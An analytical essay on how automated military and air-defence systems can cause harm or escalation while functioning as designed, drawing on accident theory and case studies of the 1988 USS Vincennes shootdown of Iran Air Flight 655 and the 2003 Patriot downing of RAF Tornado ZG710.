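# Escalation without malfunction: how automated military and security systems can cause harm while working as intended

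## How a system can work as intended and still cause harm

Armed forces and security services use automated systems to watch for and classify threats, and in some cases to fire on them without waiting for an order. These systems can fail because of a broken chip or a software bug, but they can also kill the wrong people or push a crisis closer to war while applying their rules exactly as their designers intended. Most of the theory about this second kind of harm comes from engineers and sociologists who study accidents in nuclear plants, aircraft and spacecraft.

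In a hypothetical case, two hostile neighbours, East and West, each guard their border with an automated battery. West's battery fires at any aircraft that crosses the border and does not answer a coded radio query. East's battery fires at the launch point of any missile whose path leads into East. Both rules are sensible, since a silent intruder may carry a bomb and a missile in flight leaves only seconds to respond. Wind then carries a surveyor's drone from East into West. The drone has no equipment for answering queries, so West's battery launches an interceptor, which flies east toward the drone and the border behind it. East's radar detects a missile heading into East, its computer correctly calculates the launch point, and its battery destroys the launcher and its crew. West also has a rule for responding to such a strike, so the exchange can continue. Technicians on both sides later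 check the logs and find that every component worked correctly.

### Reliability, safety and "normal accidents"

Both batteries in the example are reliable, but neither is safe while the other is across the border. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, define reliability as the probability that a component meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions, and safety as freedom from unacceptable losses. Neither property implies the other. A chemical plant that makes its product every day while poisoning the neighbourhood is reliable but unsafe, and a plant that nobody built is safe but produces nothing. Improving one property can also reduce the other. An aircraft carrier could cut its landing accidents by admitting only its best pilots, in perfect weather, but it would then be little use for combat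 training.

The best-known theory of accidents in complicated technology grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will produce serious accidents however careful the staff are, and he called these accidents "normal" for that reason. He blamed the combination of two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) explains interactive complexity as the potential for unplanned interactions between parts, in sequences that operators cannot see or cannot immediately understand. Tight coupling means that "there is no slack or buffer or give between two ...", so a change in one part reaches the next before anybody can step in. The phrase is Perrow's, quoted in *Safety, Unintentional Risk and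 Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. When a system has both properties, operators have difficulty seeing what is wrong and too little time to find out. At Three Mile Island, the operators disbelieved some of their instruments because the readings did not fit what they thought the plant could do.

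Perrow also distrusted added safety devices because he thought each one created new interactions. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that had been added to a Michigan reactor as an extra safety feature broke off and stopped the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

The border exchange is tightly coupled, and it is also complex because neither side's crew knows the other side's rule. But Perrow's theory does not quite cover it. Perrow defined an accident as a failure in a subsystem or in the system as a whole, and accidents in his theory typically start with something small going wrong. Nothing went wrong in that sense in the border exchange.

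Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies software and safety, argues that an accident can happen without any component failing. Her standard example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA probe. As its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced spurious signals, which was normal and expected. The programmers had been told that those signals meant touchdown, so the software shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air, and it crashed. The legs, software and engines all met their requirements, but nobody had worked out how the leg signals would affect the engine control.

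Leveson's general model is called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Its central idea is to treat safety "as a control problem rather than a reliability problem", a line Little quotes in *System safety* (2018). McCarthy (2013) explains in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, a thesis Leveson supervised, that a controller, whether a person or a machine, needs a goal, a way to act, feedback, and a model of the process it controls. Accidents most often happen when that model stops matching the process. East's computer tracked the missile exactly, but its model of the situation was wrong and had no category for a missile chasing a drone.

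The car industry has turned a version of this idea into a standard. Its older standard, ISO 26262, deals with hazards from malfunctioning electronics and assumes that the intended function is safe. That assumption no longer holds for cars that steer or brake using cameras and algorithms. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) therefore issued ISO 21448 on the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers hazards from "functional insufficiencies", which are gaps in the specification or working components that do not perform well enough for the conditions. An insufficiency can have no effect for years until a triggering condition activates it.

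One of the standard's examples involves a car that steers itself on the highway and a camera that checks whether the driver is paying attention. For someone to get hurt, three things have to happen at once, none of which requires a part to break: a road condition makes the car take a wrong path, some other condition stops the camera from detecting inattention, and the driver is inattentive.

The standard applies to road vehicles and does not cover cyberattacks. The analogy with weapons is weaker on the second point, because an enemy searches for a weapon's triggering conditions in order to exploit them, which other drivers do not normally do with a car. UNIDIR lists spoofing, jamming and decoys among the ways a weapon system can end up doing something its owners never wanted.

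### Four routes to harm

The accidents and near-accidents of military automation tend to follow four routes, and one incident can follow several of them.

**An accurate report is misread.** This has a long history in aviation. UNIDIR notes accidents in which the autopilot worked correctly but the interface was confusing, the crew was distracted, or the pilots misunderstood what the autopilot was doing. Adding automation to compensate for human weakness changes the operator's job and often makes it harder, because the operator must now keep track of the machine as well as the outside world.

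**A rule is satisfied by something it was not meant for.** An automatic rule has to use things a sensor can measure as stand-ins for what matters. West's battery used position and silence as stand-ins for hostility, and the lander's software used a leg signal as a stand-in for the ground. Most of the time the stand-in works. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, remarks that autonomous systems "will do precisely what they are programmed to do", which makes them dependable or maddening, depending on whether the programmed action suits the situation. A person might see a plastic drone wobbling in the wind and wonder whether the rule should apply to it, but the rule has no step for raising that question.

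**Old or false data are processed correctly.** The rule may be a good one and the operator may read the output perfectly, but the database describes a building as it was years ago, or an enemy has fed the sensor a false signal. This is the simplest form of McCarthy's mismatch between model and process. The error is hard to catch from the output alone, because a correct calculation from a stale record looks the same as one from a fresh record.

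Two responses can each be correct and still create danger together. Leveson and colleagues describe near misses at busy airports in which a pilot broke off a landing and climbed away, as pilots should when a landing looks dangerous, and came too close to another aircraft taking off on a crossing runway. More skilled pilots would not remove that danger, so the airport has to change its procedures or its runways. No comparable authority can impose such changes on two hostile states. If their systems react to each other faster than people can intervene, the result could be what some analysts call a "flash war".

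### Kinds of escalation, and where people stand

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. So the same act can be escalation to one side and routine to the other. During NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia, planners picked Tomahawk cruise missiles for an air-defence target purely because they suited the job. Serb leaders took the missiles' first appearance as a major step up in the war. RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study of escalation for the US Air Force, uses that episode to show how hard thresholds are to predict, and distinguishes three mechanisms:

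- Deliberate escalation is a step whose author knows that it will, or may well, cross a threshold. Germany's unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War is an example.
- Inadvertent escalation comes from a deliberate act whose author did not expect the other side to see it as escalatory. In 1950 United Nations forces advanced into North Korea, and China entered the war.
- Accidental escalation comes from an act that nobody in authority intended. In August 1940 German bombers hit London by mistake. Britain raided Berlin the following night, which contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz.

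The border exchange is hard to classify as either accidental or inadvertent. It looks accidental because no minister in West meant to fire toward East that evening. It can also be seen as inadvertent, because West's commanders had adopted the firing rule on purpose months before, without expecting East to treat an interceptor as an attack. RAND calls the three mechanisms ideal types and expects real events to mix them.

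The classification matters mainly because the remedies differ. A threat can deter someone who is choosing to escalate, but it does nothing to stop someone who does not realize they are escalating. That person needs to learn how the other side will see the act. RAND's advice for preventing accidents includes better training, careful rules of engagement (orders on when a force may fire) and highly reliable equipment. More reliable equipment would not have helped at the border. The remedies can also conflict, because measures that deter a deliberate attack may raise the chance of an accident.

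How often such incidents lead to war is disputed. In an article posted by the Washington think tank CNAS (2024), Erik Lin-Greenberg argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts have begun without policymakers' authorization. This is a good reason not to treat every incident as a near-war, but a weaker reason to dismiss concerns about escalation short of war. Lin-Greenberg accepts that incidents can escalate a crisis, and the crew of West's launcher would be dead whether or not a war followed.

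The usual proposal for preventing such outcomes is to involve a person, who either must approve each action (a human in the loop) or can stop a system that otherwise acts on its own (a human on the loop). Scharre measures a system's potential for damage by the hazard of its task and the time before someone corrects it, and regards the approving human as a natural fail-safe because that person can halt a weapon that starts to go wrong. This argument is strong for a weapon that visibly misbehaves but weaker for the battery in the example. An officer asked to approve West's shot would read "unidentified, over the line, no reply", all of it true, and would probably approve. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it, would make approval even more likely.

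A different piece of information, such as a camera image of the drone, might have helped. A procedure called staged confirmation applies this idea by requiring new evidence or a further approval before each more serious step. This uses up decision time, the interval between learning of a possible threat and the last moment when a response is still useful.

### Is it all just bad specification?

An engineer may object that systems said to be "working as intended" in these cases simply had bad specifications. West's rule should have excluded small drones, and the lander's software should have ignored leg signals at high altitude. On this view, the solution is to write better requirements.

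There is much truth in the objection that these harms come from mistakes in specifying and designing the system. Dulac and colleagues trace most software-related accidents to errors in the requirements, meaning misunderstandings about what the software should do in some circumstance. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, cites research on military aviation mishaps that puts 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant decisions at the concept development stage, long before a crew touches the equipment. Ding criticizes both Perrow and Perrow's critics for starting their analysis only once the system is in the field. If the objection shifts some of the blame from a tired operator to the people who wrote and bought the system, that is an improvement. Even ISO grants that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults, but it keeps the two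 separate because they require different measures.

The line between a malfunction and a system working as intended is sometimes blurred. In 1991 a Patriot missile battery failed to stop an Iraqi Scud that hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's computer had a software bug that made its timing less precise during long continuous running, which would ordinarily count as a malfunction. But Ding reports that specialists knew about the bug and had already written a patch, which they gave low priority because they wrongly assumed that crews would not run the computer for so long without a restart.

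The objection goes too far when it treats "faulty specification" as a complete explanation. After any accident, one can name a requirement that would have prevented it, so the claim that the specification was at fault can never turn out false. Nor does the claim help anyone find the missing requirement beforehand. In the border case, it is also unclear whose specification was deficient. Each battery's rule made sense for one side. Nobody wrote a requirement for the two batteries together, and nobody could have, because East and West keep their firing rules secret from each other. Commanders have reason to do so, since a predictable system is easier to defeat.

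The distinction matters most to operators, because fault detection compares what a system does with what its design prescribes. When the system follows its design, no alarm sounds, the self-test passes, and reviewers find no fault in the logs. The crew gets no hint that the output is suspect, and after the event the battery may well go back into service with the same rule. Scharre's interval before correction can then be very long.

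A backup computer with the same rule and the same data offers little help either, because it will produce the same result, and the match will look like confirmation. Independent confirmation has to come from a source that would not be wrong for the same reason. Engineers call a flaw shared by a system and its backup a common cause, and it defeats duplicated hardware as easily as software. Dulac and colleagues give the example of an airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines on a flight out of Miami because mechanics had left the seals off each one.

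Inquiries, like operators, can miss a problem in a system that meets its requirements. In 2017 the destroyer USS *John McCain* hit an oil tanker near the Strait of Malacca, and ten sailors died. The Navy at first blamed the crew and reported that the software had performed flawlessly. Ding points out that this is true only if software failure is defined narrowly, as not meeting requirements. Later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software, and the Navy's own review criticised designers for adding automation without considering its effect on experienced operators.

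### Can good organisations prevent it?

Perrow's pessimism drew a reply from researchers who studied organisations with dangerous work and good safety records, such as aircraft carriers and US air traffic control. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Karl Weick and others called them high-reliability organisations. *High reliability organizations* (Little, 2019) quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan's summary of their view, which is that a well-designed organisation can compensate for known human weaknesses, even though people are not perfectly rational. Such organisations dwell on possible failures, learn from near misses and build in redundancy. In a crisis, they give authority to the people closest to the problem.

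Leveson and colleagues criticise both camps. Perrow's chart of dangerous industries puts nuclear weapons and aircraft in the most accident-prone corner, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash, while refineries and mines, which the chart ranks as less prone to such accidents, often have bad records. Perrow admitted that the ratings might be partly circular, with "tight coupling" inferred from a high accident rate. The carriers and control towers are safe largely because their designers loosened the coupling. Controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake, and they divide the sky into sectors with limited traffic between them. Coupling is therefore a choice, which weakens the case for Perrow's fatalism. The military equivalent would be a wide buffer zone between East and West, or a pause before return fire, though either would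 weaken defence somewhat.

The carrier studies are also limited because researchers observed the ships in peacetime, when a captain could postpone flying in bad weather. The much-admired rule that even the lowest-ranking sailor may stop a landing works because stopping a landing is almost always safe. A battery commander with a missile apparently on the way has no such safe option, because holding fire may be fatal.

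Sagan tested the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the archives on American nuclear weapons. If organisation and discipline can prevent accidents anywhere, they should do so there, where the stakes are highest and the military has every reason to take care. Sagan found a long series of near-catastrophes. He also stresses, in a comparison that UNIDIR reproduces, that complex systems need decisions made on the spot by people who can see what is happening, while tightly coupled ones need central rules that everyone follows at once. Automating a battery resolves this conflict entirely in favour of the central rule, years in advance.

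Leveson and colleagues observe that the near misses Sagan describes could show either how lucky the United States was or how well its defences held. Luck seems the better explanation for the cases in which a single officer's doubt, rather than any planned safeguard, stopped the sequence. Sagan has remained pessimistic. In *On the Brink*, a review of a later history of nuclear accidents, Sagan wrote that accidents will happen and that American nuclear policy too often seems based on the opposite assumption.

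## USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai. All 290 people on board died. The ship carried Aegis, then the US Navy's most advanced air-defence system, which links a long-range radar to computers, displays and missiles. Aegis tracked the airliner correctly from take-off until the missiles hit it, yet several people at its consoles believed an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving towards the ship.

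The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) is the fullest record. It is usually called the Fogarty report after the inquiry's leader, Rear Admiral William Fogarty. The investigators had the ship's data tapes, which recorded the radar's measurements and most operators' button presses, but no recording of the crew's main internal voice circuit. Much of the account of what people saw and said to each other therefore depends on memory.

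### The seven minutes

American warships were escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS *Stark* by mistake, killing 37 sailors, and the Navy then told its captains that they did not have to wait to be fired on before shooting. By July 1988 the captains had warnings of an attack around the Fourth of July, and Iran had just moved at least one F-14 to Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both fighters and airliners.

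On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired on the *Vincennes*'s helicopter. The cruiser and a frigate, USS *Elmer Montgomery*, went after the boats and opened fire at 06:43 GMT. Four minutes later Flight 655 took off, 27 minutes late, on a course that led towards the cruiser. The Fogarty report gives this sequence, with distances in nautical miles:

| Time (GMT) | What the radar recorded | What the crew did |
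|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles away, 900 feet | Labelled the track "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, 334 knots | Reported a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet, 350 knots | Told headquarters they would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet, 360 knots | Held fire and repeated the warnings |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet, 371 knots | Began to report falling altitude late in this minute |
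| 06:54:05 | About 12 miles, 12,370 feet, 380 knots | Captain turned the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet, 383 knots | First missile hit |

The first label came from a standing order covering every track originating in Iran. The F-14 report came from the identification supervisor, who was using identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio system in which an aircraft answers a coded query. Flight 655 answered only in Mode III, which civil and military aircraft both use. But the supervisor also saw a reply in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. A colleague then tagged the track "F-14" on the large screens in front of the captain, Will Rogers.

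Rogers had under four minutes between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and he spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats. One of the ship's two guns had jammed. To aim the other, the crew swung the ship round at 30 knots, which threw books and loose equipment across the control room. One officer stood up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it.

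The aircraft's silence was weak evidence of hostile intent, though it seemed suspicious. The crew sent many of their warnings on a military distress frequency, and the task force's briefing for arriving ships had said that commercial aircraft would not answer there. The rest went out on the civilian distress frequency, which the pilot probably was not monitoring while climbing and talking to air traffic control. Even if he had heard them, he might not have recognised his aircraft in a message to an "unidentified aircraft" on a given course and speed. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*, only one warning could not have been mistaken as meant for another aircraft, and a different ship sent it about 40 seconds before the launch.

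Obeying such a warning was not always safe either. On 8 June a British Airways flight near Dubai had answered a challenge from another American warship and turned as directed, which led to a near miss with another airliner.

In the last half minute before Rogers fired, the tactical information coordinator, who passed air reports to the command team, announced that the aircraft was losing altitude. Three others on watch supported this, though perhaps not independently. The tapes show that the aircraft climbed steadily throughout.

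### What "performed as designed" covered

Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the findings and wrote that Aegis "performed as designed" and had collected accurate sensor data. He added that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it tracked, a judgment left to people. Both points are correct, but the design also affected what those people saw.

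One difficulty was the IFF equipment's "range gate", which fixed the distance from which the equipment would accept replies. The supervisor set the gate to query an aircraft, but it did not automatically follow the aircraft as it moved. The supervisor left the gate near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the Airbus flew on towards the ship. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far, so a military aircraft on the ground could have answered the query. The investigators thought this was the likely source of the Mode II reply. The main Aegis computer never attached that reply to Flight 655, and held only the airliner's Mode III code, 6760. But the supervisor had read the Mode II reply on a separate indicator and announced it to the whole team.

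The large screens could show a track's position, course and speed, but not its altitude in real time. To find out whether an aircraft was climbing, someone had to compare successive figures on a small console readout. Rogers did not normally use the readout and relied on operators who had more training with it. The large screens also let a sailor attach any label of up to 24 characters to a track, so the mistaken "F-14" appeared beside accurate radar data, without the altitude that might have raised doubts.

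In these instances, people misread accurate output. The standing order was a different kind of problem, because it worked as written and covered every airliner leaving Iran. The rules of engagement required a captain to positively identify an aircraft before firing, unless it committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. But the supplementary orders warned that a suicide attacker would probably look normal until the last moment, so an airliner flying normally could do little to prove itself harmless. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, said in his endorsement that he would have the labelling guidance corrected.

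### Did the crew read another aircraft's altitude?

Fogarty's explanation for the false descent was "scenario fulfillment". Navy medical experts suggested that the coordinator, once convinced that an F-14 was attacking, unconsciously made new data fit that belief. The report also allows for a simpler mistake, in which the coordinator confused range with altitude or called out falling ranges that listeners took for altitudes.

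Rogers later offered another account, and *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, gives the fullest version of it. The *Vincennes* first gave the airliner track number 4474. The frigate USS *Sides* was also tracking it and reported it over the ships' data link as 4131. Aegis identified the two tracks as the same aircraft, adopted 4131 and released 4474 for reuse, without alerting anyone. Another ship then used 4474 for an American A-6 attack jet over the Gulf of Oman. When Rogers asked what 4474 was doing, an operator typed in the old number and got data on the A-6, which was descending at about 450 knots. If this account is correct, Aegis returned accurate data for the number entered, but that number no longer referred to the airliner.

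The Fogarty report's timeline supports part of this. It records the change of number, the reuse of 4474 for a friendly aircraft, and a console operator calling up 4474 for five seconds at 06:52. The report still rules out a track mix-up because no two aircraft shared the number 4131, but that does not address Rogers's explanation, which depends on the reuse of 4474.

The crew's recollections are mixed evidence. Some remembered a speed of 445 to 455 knots, which fits the A-6 better than the Airbus. But several remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which matches the Airbus as it fell, about half a minute after the missiles hit. Dotterway's statistical comparison of the tapes with the testimony favours the presence of a second aircraft, though she concedes it is unclear whether anyone passed the A-6 reading to the rest of the team. Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's history office, treats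 the mix-up as established in *The Fog of War*.

It probably did happen at one console, but it is harder to see how a single five-second look could have produced the repeated reports of descent more than a minute later. The look may have suggested that the aircraft was descending, and the coordinator's conviction may then have led to the later reports.

### The same aircraft seen from USS Sides

The *Sides* was about 18 miles from the *Vincennes*, and the data link gave its captain, David Carlson, nearly the same picture. Carlson also heard the aircraft labeled an F-14, but he judged it "not a threat". It was climbing, rather slow, and gave off no radar signals, and he knew of no case in which an F-14 had attacked a ship. He also had the *Sides* point its missile-guidance radar at the aircraft, which normally made Iranian military aircraft turn for home. This one did not react, as would be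 expected of an airliner with no equipment to detect the radar.

Cox writes that Carlson had assessed the aircraft as a civilian airliner. But in the interview that the U.S. Naval Institute published, Carlson says he was still thinking of it as an F-14 and saw no sign of an attack. Some of his crew had recognised a commercial transponder code, but he learned this only after the missiles had hit. His case suggests that a captain could accept the wrong identification and still make the right decision if he knew the aircraft's correct altitude.

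Carlson was not under the same pressure, because the *Sides* was not fighting gunboats and the aircraft was due to pass it at a distance. He was puzzled when the *Vincennes* announced that it would fire. But he doubted his own assessment, which was correct, and kept it to himself because he thought the *Vincennes*, a better-equipped Aegis cruiser with an intelligence team aboard, "must know something I don't know". Carlson later accepted some responsibility for not pressing Rogers to look again.

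### How reasonable was the decision?

The official finding was that Rogers acted prudently on what he had been told. He believed that a hostile aircraft was closing at five or six miles a minute, and he wanted to engage it before it came much nearer than ten miles, because his own missiles would be less effective at closer range. Iran's Maverick missiles could reach a ship from up to 13 miles. Rogers had already let the aircraft pass the 20-mile point at which he had said he would fire. Crowe concluded that "there was no other prudent or responsible course", and mainly blamed Iran for letting an airliner fly into a gun battle.

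Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci said that the crew's errors, even taken together, were not decisive, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. He argued that even if nobody had mentioned an F-14, the aircraft would have remained "assumed hostile" and the crew would still have treated it as a potential threat. This argument has some force as a defence of the crew, but it is also a serious criticism of the standing order, because it implies that an airliner could be in danger even if every operator read every display correctly.

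The official file contains conflicting views on how much the false descent mattered. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have settled the issue, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have engaged if he had relied only on the information in the ship's own computer. Crist and Fogarty have the better case, because altitude is, according to the same report, one of the most useful indicators that an aircraft has no hostile intent.

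Critics point to the ship's conduct before the final minutes. On 2 June the *Vincennes* crowded an Iranian warship that was lawfully searching a merchant vessel, until headquarters told the cruiser to back off. The crew of the *Sides* nicknamed the *Vincennes* "Robocruiser". According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, the helicopter pilot flew closer to the gunboats on 3 July than his orders allowed. The cruiser then chased the boats into Iranian waters, which the first public version of the investigation left out. Rogers asked for permission to fire, saying that the boats were closing, and received it at 06:41, but they did not turn towards him until 06:42. Cox, writing for the Navy, confirms that the cruiser entered Iranian waters and thinks the shots near the helicopter were probably a warning.

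If the critics are right, Rogers's lack of time was partly his own doing, because a gunfight he could have avoided left him little attention for the aircraft. That would weaken the claim that nothing on the American side could have prevented the disaster, though the decision at 06:54 would have been no easier. The critics' account relies heavily on Carlson, who had disputed Rogers's version of events, but the timing of the boats' turn comes from the cruiser's own tapes, as reported in Crowe's 1992 testimony to Congress.

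### How Iran read it

The crew passed its errors up the chain of command. The *Vincennes* reported that it had shot down an F-14 descending through 7,800 feet at 445 knots, and the Pentagon's first public description drew on the same information. Two days after the shootdown, the Los Angeles Times' *Focus on Aegis Electronic System* quoted a RAND analyst as saying that the flight "looked for all the world like an attack profile". In August, the Pentagon released findings that showed the opposite.

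Iran's government rejected the explanation that the shootdown was an accident and, according to the fact-checking website Snopes, considered it an intentional and unlawful act by the United States. Cox reports that Iranians still hold this view. The American response did little to dispel it. Crist issued a mild letter of censure to the officer who advised Rogers on air threats, but Carlucci had it withdrawn, and Rogers received a medal at the end of his tour. Tehran also found it hard to believe that the world's most advanced air-defence ship could mistake a climbing airliner for a diving fighter.

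The shootdown did not widen the fighting at sea. The gunboats broke off to search for survivors, and about two weeks later Iran accepted a United Nations ceasefire resolution that it had resisted for a year. Historians often link the two events, arguing that Iranian leaders took the attack as a sign that the United States was ready to enter the war fully on Iraq's side, and so saw little hope in fighting on. The shootdown was almost certainly not the only cause, since Iraq had been winning on land since April and the US Navy had badly damaged Iran's fleet the same month. But if the historians are right, Iran's mistaken belief that the attack was deliberate helped to end the war. The same belief could as easily have led a stronger or less exhausted state to retaliate.

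### What could have fitted into five minutes

No American fighter was close enough to identify the aircraft by sight. The ship had only one radio for civilian frequencies, and retuning it to reach air traffic control could take an hour. The crew checked the airline timetable, but the flight was late. Cox adds that the control room was dark and the time zones were confusing.

Two checks also had no effect. After the F-14 report, the tactical information coordinator queried the aircraft again and got only Mode III, but this did not change his mind because Iranian military aircraft sometimes used Mode III too. The admiral at headquarters in Bahrain approved the plan to fire on condition that the ship warned the aircraft first. But headquarters had no usable live data link, so his only information about the threat came from the *Vincennes* itself.

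The easiest useful check was to look at the aircraft's altitude. Crist noted that Rogers's air-warfare adviser had the figure on the console in front of him. Two readings ten seconds apart would have shown a rise of roughly 250 feet. The ship had two sources for the altitude, its own radar and the airliner's transponder, and both showed a climb. Crowe recommended that a senior officer confirm any report that changes the captain's understanding of the situation just as he is about to fire, and that the large screens show whether an aircraft is "ascending" or "descending".

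Rogers could also have asked Carlson what the *Sides* had on radar. The frigate had come under Rogers's command at 06:51, and a question by radio would have taken a few seconds. Carlson's answer would have come from a different radar and from a crew that was not in a gunfight. It would have been only partly independent, because the *Sides* had picked up the F-14 label from the *Vincennes*, but Carlson had checked the altitude himself. Rogers chose to wait at the 20-mile point, and more than a minute passed before he turned the key. That was enough time for either check, but the crew had no procedure that called for one. They spent the pause repeating their warnings to an aircraft whose pilots probably could not hear them.

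## Patriot missile batteries in Iraq, 2003

In 2003, American soldiers in Kuwait shot down a British jet because their display showed it as an enemy missile. Unlike the crew of the *Vincennes*, who had misread an accurate display, the soldiers read theirs correctly. The computer had applied its classification rule as written, but the rule was far too broad.

### How a Patriot battery classifies a target

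Patriot is the US Army's main defence against aircraft and missiles, and has been in service since 1984. A battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station in a van, where two people watch the screens and run the engagement. The radar tracks each object, and the battery sends it an IFF (identification friend or foe) query. The computer compares the object's flight profile and other characteristics, including any failure to reply, with stored criteria for different threats, then marks the track with a symbol. A fast descent towards the battery with no IFF reply can match the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals and so threatens the battery itself.

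In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, although the crew can still abort the missile in flight. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected there would have been a warhead, whereas Patriot works much lower, among friendly jets and other traffic. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who began studying Patriot in the late 1970s. His main objection is that the automatic mode is nearly all or nothing, giving operators few points at which to influence the computer's decisions.

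When the Army introduced Patriot, its guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to work through each step of an engagement. There were anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, but no losses. According to Hawley, the Army came out of the war trusting the automatic mode too much.

### The loss of Tornado ZG710

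On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Royal Air Force Tornado, serial number ZG710, was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The fullest public account of the flight is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of the RAF's Board of Inquiry.

As the pilot began to descend, the Tornado's path met Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The crew of a nearby battery, who had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles, saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery queried the track and got no IFF reply. The crew fired in self-defence, and the interceptor hit the aircraft at about 18,000 feet, killing the pilot and the navigator instantly.

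The Board says the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's efforts to fit the system to its operators, gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments, but the difference matters because the Board also found that waiting would probably have saved the aircraft. As its path changed, the computer would have reclassified it. But the Army had trained its Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and waiting could have been fatal if the target had been a real missile.

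The crew also had very little other information. Their battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so they could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They had no data link to show them what other radars detected. No one had loaded the codes for IFF Mode 1, a simple unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used, so the battery could query aircraft only in Mode 4, which is encrypted.

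The Tornado's IFF almost certainly had a fault. The Board thought a power failure was the most likely explanation, and found that some power failures would not trigger a warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had tested Mode 4 successfully before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight, but there is no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. The Board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement.

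The Tornado is therefore a mixed case, because a part on the aircraft probably malfunctioned but the Patriot battery worked as intended for the inputs it received. The missing Mode 1 codes, which the Board lists as a contributory factor and McCarthy describes as a double-check on Mode 4, may also matter less than they seem to. If the IFF had lost power, it might not have answered in either mode, and both checks would have failed for the same reason. A data link to other radars would have been a more independent source of information.

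### What the inquiries found

The Board named eight contributory factors, only one of which involved a broken part. The classification criteria were broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide. The Board thought they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. The rules of engagement did not stop a crew from firing at a friendly aircraft that the computer had classified as a missile. Training had concentrated on generic threats and not taught crews to recognise false alarms.

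The US inquiry published its result on the same day in May 2004. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), investigators found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, and found no negligence. US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed transponder. The British defence minister Ivor Caplin told Parliament that the wide criteria and the weak rules of engagement were also factors (Caplin, 2004).

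The British account is more useful for preventing another accident, because transponder failures were foreseeable. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" in the war and in many earlier exercises. If a computer treats a missing transponder reply as a sign of a missile, a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder has to look harmless from its flight path, and the Tornado did not look harmless on its landing approach. The American finding that the crew obeyed the rules clears them of blame, but it implies that another crew under the same rules would probably have fired too.

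McCarthy applies Leveson's control model to each level of command, asking what people there believed and what they failed to pass on. An investigation limited to broken parts would have ended with the Tornado's IFF and a recommendation for a better cockpit warning. Air planners had set the speeds and heights for landing at Ali Al Salem without accounting for the nearby Patriot batteries, so the Tornado's crew flew into danger by following their instructions. Commanders had deliberately let the battery operate without its links because troops needed protection from missiles. The radio relay was too slow for a question about a track in the last minute, but headquarters could have used it earlier to send narrower criteria, which the battery's crew could have entered by hand.

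McCarthy also notices a weakness in how ground crews tested IFF. If they load the wrong set of codes into an aircraft and then test it with the same set, the aircraft will still pass. McCarthy therefore wants the check to use an independent source, and wants further checks during the flight.

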